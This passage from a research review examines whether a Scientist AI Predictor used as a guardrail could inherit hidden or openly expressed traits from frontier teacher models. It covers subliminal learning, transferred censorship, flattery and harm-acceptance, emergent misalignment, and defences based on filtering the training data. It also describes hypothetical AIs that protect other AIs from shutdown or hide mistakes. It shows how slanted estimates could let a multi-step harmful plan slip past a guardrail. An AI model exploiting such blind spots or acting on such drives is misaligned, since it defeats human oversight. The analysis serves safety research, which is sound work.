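With these figures, waiting for the clean guardrail is better than relying on the other one only if the period that matters is longer than six years. Using the other one until the clean one is ready is better than either alone. LawZero's plans are similar, with a guardrail for existing models first and perhaps a new model later.

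The calculation assumes that the first guardrail does no harm. If companies released more dangerous agents because they trusted it, the advantage of having it early could disappear. Building it first could also delay the clean system by using up that system's money and staff. The second system would be clean only if its developers kept everything the first had written or labelled out of the training data.

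## What carries a hidden trait, and whether a different network can pick it up

Keeping frontier models out of the training is worthwhile only if their hidden traits would otherwise reach the Predictor. Whether the results for language models apply to a different kind of network depends on how the traits pass from teacher to student. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which differ on what the student must have in common with its teacher.

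Any explanation of how a hidden trait passes between models has to account for a link between the data and the trait. A teacher model with a preference for cats writes slightly different numbers from one without it, but a student could learn to write such numbers without picking up the preference. The student's preference changes only if writing those numbers and preferring cats are connected inside its network. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* contrasts two possible sources of this connection. It might come from human writing. For example, a model that prefers cats might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. Other networks that learned from similar writing would probably share such a connection. Or it might be an accident of one network's weights, in which case a new network would lack it.

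### Divergence tokens

Much of a teacher's output contains no information about its trait. A teacher will usually put a comma after a number in a comma-separated list, whichever animal it prefers. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) looked for the exceptions in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*. They call these divergence tokens, the points where teachers with different preferences would predict different next tokens. If a teacher that prefers cats would continue a list with 384 and one that prefers owls would continue it with 391, the number at that point is a divergence token. According to a summary in *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026), only about 5 per cent of tokens are divergence tokens, but they carry most of the signal.

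Schrodi and colleagues also tested an earlier explanation, token entanglement, which holds that a model's output layer ties certain numbers to certain animals, so making "087" more likely also makes "owl" more likely. They found that traits still passed when students trained only on tokens without such ties. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) used two measures of entanglement to try to predict which traits would pass, but the correlations were mostly below 0.2.

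Blank and colleagues object that divergence tokens show where the signal is but not how it changes the student's preferences, so these tokens do not support a firm prediction about a new architecture. A Predictor trained on a teacher's text would be trained on the same divergence tokens as any other student, but their effect would depend on the Predictor's own connections between numbers and cats. Schrodi and colleagues found a few modest cases of transfer between different models through number lists, so such connections are not always unique to one model.

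### Number frequencies

The teacher may pass on a hidden trait simply by writing some numbers more often than others. To test this, Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's 10,000 lists. They then took lists from the unbiased base model and replaced every number with a random draw from those frequencies, so no number depended on the prompt or on the numbers around it.

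For a Pythia-160M teacher that preferred dogs, students gave "dog" an average probability of 0.730 after training on the real lists, 0.459 after training on the resampled ones, and 0.011 after training on the control lists. The resampled lists therefore kept

(0.459 − 0.011) / (0.730 − 0.011) ≈ 62 per cent

of the transfer. Across four animals and three versions of Pythia-160M, the share ranged from 40 to 92 per cent. In four OLMo models with a preference for elephants, it was only 5 to 36 per cent.

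Transfer depended on which numbers were frequent. When the researchers reassigned the same frequencies among numbers with the same digit count, transfer fell almost to the control level in five of six comparisons.

In earlier experiments on larger chat models, number frequencies seemed to matter less. Cloud and colleagues shuffled a teacher's numbers across all its answers, which preserves how often each number appears but destroys the order and the connection to the prompt. Transfer fell sharply in GPT-4.1 nano, and Schrodi and colleagues got the same result in Qwen and Gemma. The carrier therefore seems to vary between models, with frequencies important in Pythia and patterns within sequences more important in the others.

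The Pythia figures also make the frequency explanation look stronger than it is. The real lists contained about one number each and the resampled lists about ten, so a student trained on the resampled lists saw many more draws from the teacher's distribution. When the researchers cut the resampled lists to one number, the share for dogs fell from 62 to 29 per cent.

Any student with the same number tokens can learn how often each number appears in the teacher's output. But learning that 384 is common changes a student's preference for dogs only if the student already associates 384 with dogs. The students in these tests came from the teacher's base model or from another checkpoint of it, so the results do not show whether the same frequencies would pass the preference to an unrelated network.

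### Trait words in soft labels

It is easier to identify what carries a hidden trait when the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities. Tang and colleagues found that a teacher that preferred bears had bear-related words among its ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as the base model did.

The researchers trained students on only the ten most likely tokens at each position, then repeated the training after removing 43 animal-name tokens from the calculation. When teacher and student shared a base model, removing those tokens greatly reduced transfer, but it stayed above the control level. When Pythia-160M taught Pythia-410M, the removal eliminated almost all transfer.

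The strong soft-label transfer between unlike models may therefore have been mostly visible inheritance. This test covered only one pair of different models, in one direction, and other pairs might behave differently. The removal would also be hard to repeat for a more serious trait. A developer could delete the short list of words associated with a liking for bears from the labels, but a tendency to excuse certain harms would affect the probabilities of many ordinary words.

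### A direction inside the network

Blank and colleagues give the most detailed account of what happens inside the student. They propose that an instruction to love cats acts like a steering vector in the teacher, and that the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's output. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Activations are the numbers a model keeps for each token and updates at every layer.

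To measure the teacher's vector, they averaged the change that the instruction made to its activations h over many prompts x:

v_teacher = average over x of [h(cat instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x)]

The student's vector is likewise the average difference between the activations of the trained student and the original model. The two vectors became more aligned during training, but in students of an unbiased teacher, the cosine between the vectors stayed at about 0.1.

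The researchers then tested whether the vectors caused the effect by changing them. Removing the teacher's vector while it wrote its lists prevented nearly all of the transfer, even with the instruction to love cats still in place. Adding the vector to the original model, without the instruction, produced lists that passed on the preference. In the trained student, resetting the activations along the student's own vector to their original values removed more than half of the trait.

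On this account, numbers can carry a preference for cats because adding a vector to the model has two effects. It makes the model talk about cats, which a filter can catch, and it makes some numbers slightly more likely, because the vector happens to overlap with directions that affect numbers in that particular network. The student learns the vector because doing so helps it reproduce the numbers, and it acquires the preference as a side effect. This would explain why preferences for raccoons and three other animals failed to pass in Qwen, where adding the vectors for those animals directly to the model never made it name them either.

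A different network would have different accidental overlaps. To test this, the researchers extracted vectors for ten traits from both Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. They checked whether steering a model with its own vector for a trait helped it predict text that the other model had written under the same trait. Each model's vectors reliably helped it predict its own text. OLMo's vectors made Qwen's numbers harder for OLMo to predict and had no effect on its predictions of Qwen's unfiltered text, which could mention the trait openly. If this is typical, a new network would find some other way to reproduce a teacher's numbers and would not acquire the preference. However, the researchers tested only two models, and they measured prediction without training either model on the other's output.

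Other results cast doubt on how general the account is. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* looked for such vectors in Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The preference passed to students whether their teachers had been steered with a vector or given an instruction, but the vectors appeared only in students of steered teachers. Blank and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, so the mechanism may depend on the model. The two groups also measured the vectors differently. The Gemma 2B and Llama study derived its reference vectors from requests such as "Tell me about cats", which might not resemble the effect of an instruction to love cats. But it also tried to learn a vector directly from the instructed teachers' lists, and this failed too.

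Tang and colleagues questioned whether the vectors predict transfer any better than the strength of the teacher's own preference. Among 102 Pythia teachers with a preference for dogs, that strength alone explained 74 per cent of the variation in how the teachers ranked by transfer. Adding the power of the teacher's steering vector explained only another 0.3 percentage points. This does not contradict the raccoon result, because Blank and colleagues compared different animals, while Tang and colleagues compared teachers with the same trait.

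The groups also disagree about training methods. Blank and colleagues found hidden transfer only when they trained a small set of added parameters with an adaptive optimizer, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. Tang and colleagues got transfer from plain gradient descent after raising the learning rate several hundredfold, and weaker transfer when they trained all the weights this way. Training all the weights with an adaptive optimizer gave no transfer at any of eight learning rates, though they used only 10,000 lists. A Predictor that trained all its weights would be safer than the students in most experiments if both of Blank and colleagues' conditions were necessary, but the transfer from plain gradient descent suggests they are not.

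### The teacher as a random network

Transfer between different models is least likely if the link between the trait and the numbers is close to noise. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* treats the teacher as something like a random network, in which any change to the instructions changes the numbers in a detectable but meaningless way. In that case, only a student with nearly the same weights could recover the trait from the numbers.

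Transfer grew stronger when researchers added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The preference changes became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. This is evidence that the signal doesn't depend on meaning. Noise should drown out connections that the model learned from human writing and create new accidental ones, so a signal that depended on meaning should have weakened.

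The researchers tried only one version of this experiment. They did not give the teacher and student different noise, so they did not measure how closely the student must match the teacher to pick up the trait. The closest existing evidence comes from the Pythia model that Tang and colleagues retrained on different hardware. Small differences in training removed much of its advantage as a student of the original.

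The random-network account also predicts that similar traits need not produce similar data. A love of tigers and a love of lions might change the numbers a teacher generates in unrelated ways. Zhao and Zhong tested something close to this by training students on the output of teachers with 30 different favourite colours and measuring how the students' preferences for all 30 colours changed. They did the same for animals, cities and trees.

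A teacher that loved emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 678 of 900 tests, some other trait in the same category gained more than the teacher's own. Teachers with related traits also tended to change their number probabilities in similar ways, and the similarity between two teachers' changes predicted how much of one teacher's trait would appear in the other's students. The correlation was 0.63 for colours and 0.36 for animals. A purely random mapping from traits to number probabilities would not produce this pattern.

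These results do not show that an unrelated network could pick up a trait from the numbers. Emerald and green might both make 17 more likely in one model and 62 more likely in another, so the mapping could be orderly within each model but differ between models. Zhao and Zhong found the same broad grouping of traits in several model families, but every student shared its teacher's base model. The random-network description is therefore too strong, though its conclusion that a student needs the teacher's own links might still be roughly right for numbers.

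### Matching output weights

The digit-recognition experiments gave the clearest evidence that a student must share its teacher's starting weights. Brockers and colleagues repeated them, again training students only on a teacher's extra outputs for random noise. They gave new random weights to one part of the student at a time to find out which starting weights matter.

| Part with new random weights | Effect on digit recognition |
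|---|---|
| Either or both hidden layers | Weaker, but recovers with enough extra outputs |
| Weights for the extra outputs | Strongly reduced |
| Weights for the digit outputs | No better than guessing |

The student still learned to recognize digits when its architecture differed from the teacher's, as long as both sets of output weights matched the teacher's at the start. This held when the student had one more or one fewer hidden layer, and when it was a convolutional network, which scans an image in small patches.

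New random weights at the digit outputs alone are enough to make a student fail, whatever its hidden layers have learned. This confirms the earlier doubt about students that start from different weights.

A short calculation shows why. As Li and colleagues point out, the two sets of outputs affect each other only through the hidden layers. Let A be the student's weights for the extra outputs and C its weights for the digit outputs. Suppose the extra outputs miss their targets by e. If training could adjust the last hidden layer's activity directly, a small step of size η would change that activity by η Aᵀe, and the digit outputs would change by

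η C Aᵀ e

If C is random, the digit outputs change in a meaningless way, even if the hidden activity has become more like the teacher's. Random output weights would give a Predictor little lasting protection, since its builders would train them.

In a language model, one matrix of output weights produces every token, so the weights for numbers (A) and for animals (C) are parts of the same matrix. If a second model were the first with its internal coordinates rotated, none of its weights would match, but A and C would have rotated together, leaving the product C Aᵀ unchanged. The same error on numbers would then have the same effect on animals. A trait might therefore pass between two language models without matching weights, as long as the relations between their words are similar. This extrapolates the digit result beyond Brockers and colleagues' experiments.

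### Log-linearity

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) develop a theory along these lines in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. They start from the observation that a language model's log-probabilities are approximately linear in the following sense:

log P(r | s, p) ≈ ψ(s) · φ(p, r)

Here s is an instruction such as "You love owls", p is a prompt and r is a response. The vector ψ depends only on the instruction, and φ only on the prompt and response. If training makes the model favour the responses that an instruction would make more likely, the training can have much the same effect as the instruction, even if none of the responses mentions owls.

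The method based on this selects examples from an existing dataset so that a model trained on them acquires a bias that is not apparent in the data. It doesn't need a teacher to generate any text. Tang and colleagues cite this work as evidence that preferences can pass between model families through filtered natural-language text.

For example, suppose a teacher represents response A by φ = (1, 0), response B by (0, 1), and a response that praises owls by their sum, (1, 1). The instruction to love owls adds (1, 2) to ψ. By the equation, this raises the log-probability of A by 1, of B by 2 and of the praise by 3.

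Suppose a student with unrelated coordinates represents A by (0, 2), B by (1, 0) and the praise by (1, 2), which is again their sum. To match the teacher on A and B, it must change its ψ by (2, 0.5). This raises the praise by 1 × 2 + 2 × 0.5 = 3, the same increase as in the teacher, although the student never trained on the praise. In another student, the praise might be A minus B, or (−1, 2). The same training would then lower the praise by 1 and slightly weaken the student's preference for owls.

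The two models must therefore relate responses to one another in the same way. Unrelated networks are unlikely to share a link between the number 384 and owls. They are much more likely to share links within ordinary prose, because both learned from human writing in which certain words, tones and opinions occur together. Tang and colleagues also note that natural-language text can carry a richer range of meaning between models than number lists can.

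If this theory is right, fresh starting weights would protect a Predictor most against meaningless carriers such as numbers and least against explanations and arguments, which a developer would most want from a frontier model. Hidden transfer would also be harder to distinguish from visible inheritance, because a reader might find nothing wrong with any one paragraph even though the collection as a whole favoured a particular attitude. The theory's weak point is that its equation is an approximation, which could describe a model well for simple preferences but poorly for conditional behaviour such as deceiving only when nobody is checking.

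### What a Predictor's output has in common with a teacher's

A Pythia model assigns a probability to each of 50,304 tokens at every step, whereas a Predictor gives one probability for one statement. None of these studies tested a network that outputs a single probability, so the consequences for trait transfer have to be inferred.

The builders might keep a conventional output for part of the training, for example by teaching the new network to continue text before giving it a single output. It would then share a vocabulary with its teacher, and the results for language models that differ from their teachers would apply to it fairly directly.

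If the network instead answers questions about statements from the beginning, the vocabulary moves from its output to its input. It might have to estimate the probability that "the next number M wrote was 384", where M is the teacher. The same weights would also produce the answer to "this action will cause serious harm", so training on one question can affect the other. If e is the difference between the correct answer and the Predictor's answer to the first question, a small training step of size η changes the log-odds for the second by about

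η K e

where K measures how far the two answers depend on the same parameters in the same way. A trait would pass only if K tended to have the right sign across many pairs of questions. For numbers, there is no reason why it should, and the small effects would tend to cancel. For prose, K could be consistently positive. Learning that M usually describes chemical leaks as minor might make the Predictor slightly more inclined to expect minor leaks, since both answers draw on the same representation of leaks. Training on the actual outcomes of leaks would push against this, where such data exist.

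The way the design labels its records might weaken the effect further, because "M wrote the following" puts the teacher's words in a context that was absent when M produced them. Hidden transfer is sensitive to context. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* found that minor changes to the context sometimes altered the effect dramatically, and that it disappeared without the standard chat markers. In Pythia, average transfer fell by roughly half when Tang and colleagues removed the example numbers from each prompt before training the student. These results give no reason, however, to expect that the label would always prevent hidden transfer.

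When the teacher is a labelling model, the Predictor may share even less with it. The Predictor receives a probability or a mark such as "fact" or "claim", and none of the teacher's words. Many records can make up for such a narrow output. In Brockers and colleagues' networks, students with a single extra output reached about 83 per cent accuracy on digits when they trained on enough noise images. However, those students' output weights matched the teacher's, whereas a Predictor's would not. The researchers' theory predicts that transfer fails completely when both the hidden layers and the weights for the extra outputs are new. That prediction applies to training on noise. Real labels concern meaningful statements, and the teacher and the Predictor would both have learned what such statements mean largely from human text.

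Three of the explanations therefore make it unlikely that a new Predictor would acquire a trait from numbers or other meaningless data. Transfer requires the same accidental overlaps as in the teacher under the steering-vector account, nearly the same weights under the random-network account, and compatible output weights according to the digit experiments. Log-linearity does not make transfer through prose unlikely, because a useful Predictor has to learn how statements relate to one another, and it would learn this from much the same writing as its teacher did.

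## Traits that pass openly through synthetic text and labels

In visible inheritance, a student can acquire a trait just by fitting data that express it, even if the student has nothing in common with its teacher.

Suppose a teacher sorts reports of chemical leaks into minor and serious ones, and calls 10 in every 100 serious when the right number is 30. The student gives the label "serious" a probability q, which it computes from an internal score z as q = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If r is the share of reports that the teacher calls serious, the student's average loss and the slope of that loss are

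L = −r ln q − (1 − r) ln(1 − q)

dL/dz = q − r

Gradient descent raises z when q is below r and lowers it when q is above r, so a student that starts at 90 per cent and one that starts at 1 per cent both end at the teacher's 10 per cent. Random starting weights affect only how long this takes. Hidden transfer depends on how the student's weights happen to connect numbers with animals, but here the data train the slanted answer directly. Only other evidence, or a way of discounting the teacher such as contextualization, can keep the student's estimate nearer to 30 per cent.

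### Censorship, style and flattery

Very few examples can be enough to pass on a trait. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, answers many questions about Chinese politics with a refusal or a stock reply favourable to China. *R1dacted* (2025) added some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary distillation examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the mixture. With 10 added answers, the student model censored 82 per cent of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With 30, it censored 95.5 per cent and also became more likely to censor other sensitive subjects. It scored 81 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 85 per cent for a student trained without censored answers, so ordinary capability tests would hardly have revealed the change.

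DeepSeek's own distilled models, by contrast, censored at most 0.3 per cent of 10,030 questions that R1 censors. The company trained these six Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, and the most likely reason for the low rate is that the data contained few censored answers. The result is also some evidence against hidden transfer between unlike models, since a very strong trait barely reached the students through a lot of text on other subjects. But the researchers had no matched control and counted only refusals and stock replies, so they could have missed a milder slant.

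Style also passes easily. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026), student models built on the same base models reproduced the grammatical patterns of whichever teacher had trained them. Working habits can pass too. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) reports that an open model trained on records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixing software acquired its teacher's full range of actions.

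An inherited style matters if another model later judges the student. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of a Mistral and a Qwen base model on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students against one another. The researchers measured how far a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeded the average of its win rates with that teacher and another judge, as a percentage of that average. If a student won 60 per cent of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 40 per cent of those judged by the other model, its average would be 50 per cent and the excess would be 10 points, or 20 per cent of the average.

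| Pair of teachers acting as judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

So the students had acquired something their own teachers favoured, even though no student was built on a model from its teacher's company. The bias was strongest on subjective questions and grew with the share of synthetic text in the training data. It did not appear between GPT-4o and Llama, so it does not affect every pair of judges.

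A developer can also pass on flattery through preference training, in which a student learns to favour a chosen model's answer over a rejected model's answer to the same prompt. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates of flattering agreement explained 76 per cent of the variation in the students' rates. By this measure, pairing a chosen model that flatters 40 per cent of the time with a rejected one that flatters 20 per cent of the time has the same expected effect as pairing rates of 20 and 10 per cent. The prompts were neutral, so a developer would have had no particular reason to check the answers for flattery.

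### Correct answers from a harm-accepting teacher

A teacher's attitude to harm can also pass through correct answers. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios that each end in a decision, producing one teacher that learned to accept harm to people and another that learned to avoid it. Both then answered science and mathematics questions, and the researchers kept only the questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly.

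In ManagerBench, an AI agent must choose between advancing its objective and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. The harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 24.9 per cent of cases and the harm-avoiding teacher in 56.3 per cent. Their students differed almost as much, including those built on IBM's Granite model.

| Student | Harm avoided after harm-accepting teacher | Harm avoided after harm-avoiding teacher | Gap in points |
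|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 58.7% | 27.7 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1% | 51.5% | 23.5 |

This case is on the border between visible and hidden transfer, because the answers contained nothing about safety but the two teachers may have reasoned in recognizably different ways. They would have predicted different words at about 2 per cent of positions, often ordinary words such as "rather" and "outcome". Leaving those positions out of training reduced the gap between the students to 19.6 points for Qwen and 9.5 for Granite. The gap also persisted after another model rewrote the answers, so it did not depend entirely on the teachers' exact wording.

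For a Predictor's builders, this result is more worrying than the number-list experiments because the data resemble what they would want from a frontier teacher, the student comes from a different company from the teacher, and the trait concerns harm. The result also fits the theory that prose carries traits between networks better than numbers do. But the effect was weaker with teachers made from a Mistral model. Granite students of those teachers hardly differed, although the teachers were 27 points apart. All the students were also finished chat models that already tended somewhat to weigh harm against other goals.

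### Training from scratch on text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did start from random weights. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. For two of the models, about 1 per cent of the training text was stories, articles and papers, written by language models, in which an AI faced a serious choice. The researchers then asked each model, in the role of an AI assistant, to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action.

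| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the synthetic text | Misaligned choices, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added text about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The content still affected behaviour when the model was freshly initialized. However, text about bad behaviour had only a modest effect, which did not extend to new scenarios. After further training as an assistant, the model whose training data had included more text about misaligned AI chose the misaligned action less often than the baseline model.

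These figures mean something different for a Predictor. The test measures how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave. A language model playing the assistant then behaves as it predicted, whereas a Predictor would only report the prediction. If a Predictor used as a guardrail learned from a teacher's stories that AI systems nearly always behave well, it might underestimate the danger from the agents it monitors, even though the same text made these language models safer. Contextualization could prevent this if it led the Predictor to treat the stories as fiction.

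### How far a narrow fault spreads

Sometimes a fault is visible in the data but its later effects are hard to foresee. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. This happened to Cloud and colleagues' teacher model after it was trained on insecure code. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) compared emergent misalignment with hidden transfer, using models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families.

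Researchers combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). They trained each model on bad answers for one combination and tested it on all twelve. Bad behaviour spread easily to other subjects when the task stayed the same, but less easily to other tasks. The researchers found the same pattern with an artificial language in which they could set the similarity of subjects and tasks exactly. In that experiment, misalignment also spread further from tasks that the model had already learned well.

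To test hidden transfer, the researchers used the misaligned models to teach fresh copies of the original model on harmless prompts. They varied the prompts and what the teacher supplied. In the Llama experiments, the original model gave misaligned answers 6.7 per cent of the time and the teachers 83.3 per cent. The students' rates were as follows.

| What the teacher supplied | Varied everyday prompts | Mathematics problems |
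|---|---|---|
| Written answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Scores for the student's own answers | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Full probabilities for each word of its answers | 71.5% | 31.8% |

Mathematics prompts transmitted much less, even with six times as many examples. To separate the effect of the data from that of the teacher, Askin and colleagues had one misaligned model write the answers and another, the teacher, supply the probabilities. A teacher that was bad at medical tutoring gave its student an average misalignment rate of 52.8 per cent with its own answers, and 51.7 per cent with answers from a model that was bad at summarizing sport. When the two models swapped roles, the rate was 12.8 per cent. The teacher determined which faults the student acquired, although the prompts controlled how much passed.

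Every student shared its teacher's base model, so these results do not show whether hidden misalignment passes to a new network. The findings on emergent misalignment are more relevant to a Predictor, because in that work the fault is visible in the training data. A Predictor's only task, in every subject, is to judge whether statements are true. If faults spread in the same way, a teacher's careless estimates in medicine could affect the student's estimates in finance or engineering.

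That analogy is uncertain, partly because emergent misalignment varies with the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that changing only the format of the examples can change how well they produce misalignment. The researchers also extracted a direction associated with misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. Removing that direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model behave worse, so the two datasets had not produced the same internal fault.

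### What each job could pass on

The most obvious use of a frontier model is to write training examples. These could pass on a preferred emphasis, a habit of omitting awkward facts, or an attitude to harm like the one Tang and Yen measured. They can also pass on social biases. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) examined six kinds of bias in models trained on mixtures of real and synthetic data, and found that inherited bias reduced performance on tasks directly related to that bias.

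A frontier model might also label each record as a fact or a claim. The main risk here is that it too readily accepts what official or fluent sources assert. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes labelling biases that keep the same direction across datasets and prompts, and political leanings that differ between models. More labels from the same model would not average out such errors. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a study of models that label in a socially desirable way, recommends treating the labelling model as part of the measuring instrument.

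The problem also affects students with a quite different architecture. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) reports that small text classifiers trained on language models' labels became less accurate and less stable, especially in rare categories. Serious harms would be a rare category in most datasets. But labelling bias is not always large. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) found no substantial tendency for models to disagree with human annotators from particular demographic groups. The choice of model, the prompt and the amount of disagreement among the annotators predicted a model's agreement with them much better than their demographics did. A sorter might therefore be least reliable on contested claims, where a Predictor most needs the claim to be marked as contested.

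A developer could also begin with a frontier model to propose explanations, although LawZero's design trains its own Explainer for this. The risk is that the model leaves out a relevant explanation. Bengio and colleagues let the Predictor improve an estimate by averaging over a small sample of proposed explanations. Suppose a valve has a 10 per cent chance of being corroded, and the chance of a leak is 30 per cent if it is corroded and 1 per cent if it isn't. The correct estimate for a leak is 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9 per cent. If the Explainer never mentions corrosion and the average covers only sound valves, the estimate is 1 per cent. The training objective penalizes explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent, but it may miss this error because every probability the Predictor gave could be consistent with the others.

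A frontier model that only estimates probabilities, and writes no text, could still pass on overconfidence, optimism or a tendency to agree with whatever the question suggests. In another of Tang and Yen's experiments, the students wrote their own answers and the teachers only scored them. Students scored by the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less often than those scored by the harm-avoiding teacher, by 7 points for Qwen and 9 for Granite.

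If the frontier model that supplied the training data also did the final evaluation of the Predictor, it might favor the traits it had passed on. A builder could reduce this risk by choosing a judge from an unrelated model family, although the results for GPT-4o and Llama show that a company's name is a poor guide to which models have similar preferences.

### Slanted beliefs and drives

These jobs would mostly give a Predictor slanted beliefs, which make its answers wrong. A drive would make its answers depend on their consequences. Suppose the evidence gives a 20 per cent chance that an AI agent is hiding its mistakes. A Predictor with a slanted belief might answer 5 per cent both for a research archive and for a decision on whether to shut the agent down. A Predictor with a drive to protect other AIs might answer 20 per cent for the archive but 5 per cent for the shutdown decision.

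Lu and Bengio want to keep out drives of this kind, and LawZero's training rules target them. LawZero says the resulting Predictor would not flatter or scheme, but would also have no concern for moral principles. It would therefore have no reason of its own to be careful about harm, and its safety would depend on whether its estimates of harm are right.

LawZero's example of a dangerous query shows how a belief could weaken that protection. A user asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55 per cent. It then estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, which is above the limit, so the system withholds the answer. A teacher model that usually assumes good intentions could teach the Predictor that nearly everyone who asks such questions is a student or safety officer. The estimated chance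 of harm might then fall below the limit without the Predictor having any goal of causing harm.

Many errors of this kind in the same direction can have the same effect as a drive. Suppose a harmful plan has 20 steps, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of causing serious harm, so that the whole plan has a 33 per cent chance. A guardrail blocks any step whose estimated chance of harm is above 1 per cent. If each estimate were independently as likely to fall above the limit as below it, all 20 steps would pass about once in a million attempts. If a slant multiplied every estimate by 0.4, each would fall to 0.8 per cent and the plan would pass every time.

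For this to happen, the slant must affect every check that would block the plan and be large enough to bring each estimate below the limit. Something must also supply the plan, since beliefs alone do not search for one, and the agent behind the guardrail could do this. Unlike a drive, a slant does not adapt. With a limit of 0.5 per cent, the guardrail in the example would block every step again, whereas a Predictor with a drive to make the plan succeed could lower its estimates further.

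Bengio and colleagues' safety argument addresses coordinated errors, whether they come from a hidden goal or from ordinary approximation, but sets aside uncoordinated honest mistakes. A teacher model's slant could cause the student to make coordinated honest mistakes, which makes the slant more serious than ordinary inaccuracy even if no drive passes to the student.

Tang and Yen's result is difficult to classify in these terms. ManagerBench states the risk of harm, so their students probably differed in how much weight they gave to harm rather than in how likely they thought it was. A Predictor does not decide how much weight to give harm. Results on ManagerBench cannot show whether a teacher's indifference to harm would lower a Predictor's estimate of harm or have no effect on it.

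### A teacher that is not a frontier model

Synthetic training data can come from a program with no tendency to flatter or protect itself. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, used a small Bayesian program as the teacher for Llama-3.1-8B. The program kept a probability for each possible hidden state of a puzzle, chose the question with the highest expected information gain, and updated its probabilities after each answer.

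In one task, the student had to work out three hidden logic circuits with at most 18 questions. The original Llama model never succeeded, but after training it solved 92.7 per cent of the puzzles. In another task, the student asked about a user's tastes and then recommended a film. A student that copied only the program's questions and recommendations found the user's best film 8.5 per cent of the time, while one that also learned to write down the program's beliefs found it 34.5 per cent of the time.

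The researchers also used Llama-3.1-70B as the teacher on the same training puzzles, with students copying only its actions. Its student solved none of the circuits, while a student that copied only the Bayesian program's actions solved 92 per cent. Llama's student was also about three percentage points worse at finding the best film. The 70B model was poor at these puzzles, so the comparison does not show that Bayesian teachers are better in general. More exact inference did not always help. On the circuits, a program with an exact posterior produced a worse student than one with an approximate posterior.

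Such a program would suit a Predictor in one respect, because the Scientist AI design already accepts the outputs of executed code as facts. The program could generate any number of problems with known posterior probabilities, and a new network could use them to practise weighing evidence. But Li, Chang and Garcia found that the skill did not transfer to a kind of puzzle the student had not trained on, though they trained each student only once. The program also needs a complete list of possible states and the probability of each answer in each state. Such a list is easy to write for 40 secret words or a few logic gates, but nobody can write one for the ways a software library might fail.

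## Whether filters and controlled tests can catch inherited traits

A project that needs knowledge no such program can supply has to use a frontier model's outputs and try to keep that model's traits out of the student. It could clean the data, restrict what the teacher supplies, or test the student after training. Almost all the evidence on these safeguards comes from language models that were deliberately given a preference for an animal.

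### Filtering by content

The obvious safeguard is to remove every example that expresses the trait. Cloud and colleagues' filters did not stop transfer between copies of one model, and stricter filters on ordinary prose have done little better. Gisler and colleagues used a language model to score each of their teacher's paraphrases for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and discarded those that scored 0.95 or less. Another model rescored a sample of the rest and rejected only about 2 per cent. After this filtering, preference for dolphins still rose by 19 percentage points, the largest gain, and preference for eagles rose by 11. The gains for elephants and wolves were between two and three points, and the gain for owls may have been chance. Blank and colleagues also found that a preference for tigers transferred in Llama 3.1 after strict filtering.

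Those students shared their teacher's base model. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) used a Qwen teacher and a Llama student. The researchers instructed the teacher to prefer owls, wolves or elephants, and had it answer everyday requests and olympiad mathematics problems. They removed every answer that contained the animal's name or one of 20 related keywords, or that a language-model judge flagged. The student still named the animal 34 per cent of the time. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) also reports that some transfer between model families survives defences applied to the data.

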